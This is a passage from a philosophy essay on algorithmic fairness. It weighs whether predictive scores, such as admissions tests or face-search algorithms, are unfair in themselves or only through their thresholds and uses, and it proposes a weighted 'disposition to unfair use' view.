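Vendors already take advantage of the first possibility. According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), they sell predictive tools on the promise of full automation, and when a tool performs poorly, they point to a warning in the fine print against using it on its own. Courts and other buyers often get a standard product not designed for the people they deal with.

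Lazar and Stone argue that predictive justice is the special responsibility of the people who design and deploy models. They also worry that justification could become circular, with an official justifying a decision by the prediction after the developer has judged the prediction by the decisions it will produce. And if developers adjust predictions to bring about the society they want, they may bypass democratic debate about what that society should be. Scantamburlo and colleagues, who hold a version of the use position, make the decision-maker responsible for fair decisions but give the developer duties too.

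The argument from responsibility is weaker than it looks. A position can be true even if somebody might use it as an excuse, and a person can be responsible for harm that someone else carries out. A company that sells a sound test to an employer it knows will misuse it has done something wrong. Hedden similarly accepts that there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm because of what others will do with it. It seems more sensible to hold people responsible for what they control and can foresee. The British police chiefs could choose a threshold for Cognitec's algorithm, but they could not stop the scores of correct and false matches from overlapping.

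### A disposition to unfair use

A possible middle position is that a score can have a disposition to produce unfair decisions across its likely uses, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. None of the philosophers above defends this view. The closest published idea is Lazar and Stone's advice to test a model over a "range of reasonable thresholds".

To state the view exactly, we would have to fix the population and the outcome, list the likely uses, and give each use u a weight w(u) for how likely it is. We would also need a measure d(u) of how unfair the decisions would be in that use. We could then combine the results by taking the weighted average, Σ w(u)d(u), with weights that add up to 1, or by taking the largest value of d(u).

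How we weight the cutoffs and how we measure unfairness can both change the verdict on a test. In Cole's case B, the true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points at a cutoff of −1, by 35 at 0 and by 19 at 1. The average difference is about 25 points if colleges are equally likely to use each cutoff, and about 21 if 80% of them use the highest and 10% use each of the others. By this measure, the test looks fairer when most colleges use the highest cutoff. But the same change makes the test look less fair if we measure a capable minority applicant's chance of admission relative to a capable majority applicant's, because that average falls from 50% to 32%. Using the greatest unfairness at any cutoff instead of an average also requires a choice. The relative chance keeps falling as the cutoff rises, so somebody has to decide which cutoffs are too unlikely to count.

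Whether this is a third position depends on where the weights come from. If they describe what colleges do, the test becomes more or less unfair whenever colleges change their admissions policies, even if its questions stay the same. The view then summarizes how the test is used, and a supporter of the use position can accept it. If the weights cover every possible cutoff regardless of what anyone does, as in Marshall Jones's general standard, the result depends only on the scores, the outcome and the population, so the view restates the test position.

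Lazar and Stone's word "reasonable" suggests another kind of weight, based on how people would be entitled to use the score. These weights would not change every time a college changed its policy, but nobody could work them out from the scores alone. This is the best case for a distinct third position, although it still explains a score's unfairness by the unfairness of possible decisions.

The idea is more practical than both older positions for someone who has to choose a score before choosing a threshold. A police force deciding between two face-search algorithms could compare their errors at all the thresholds its officers might reasonably set, without having to predict the exact threshold or wait for a wrongful arrest to find out which algorithm was worse.
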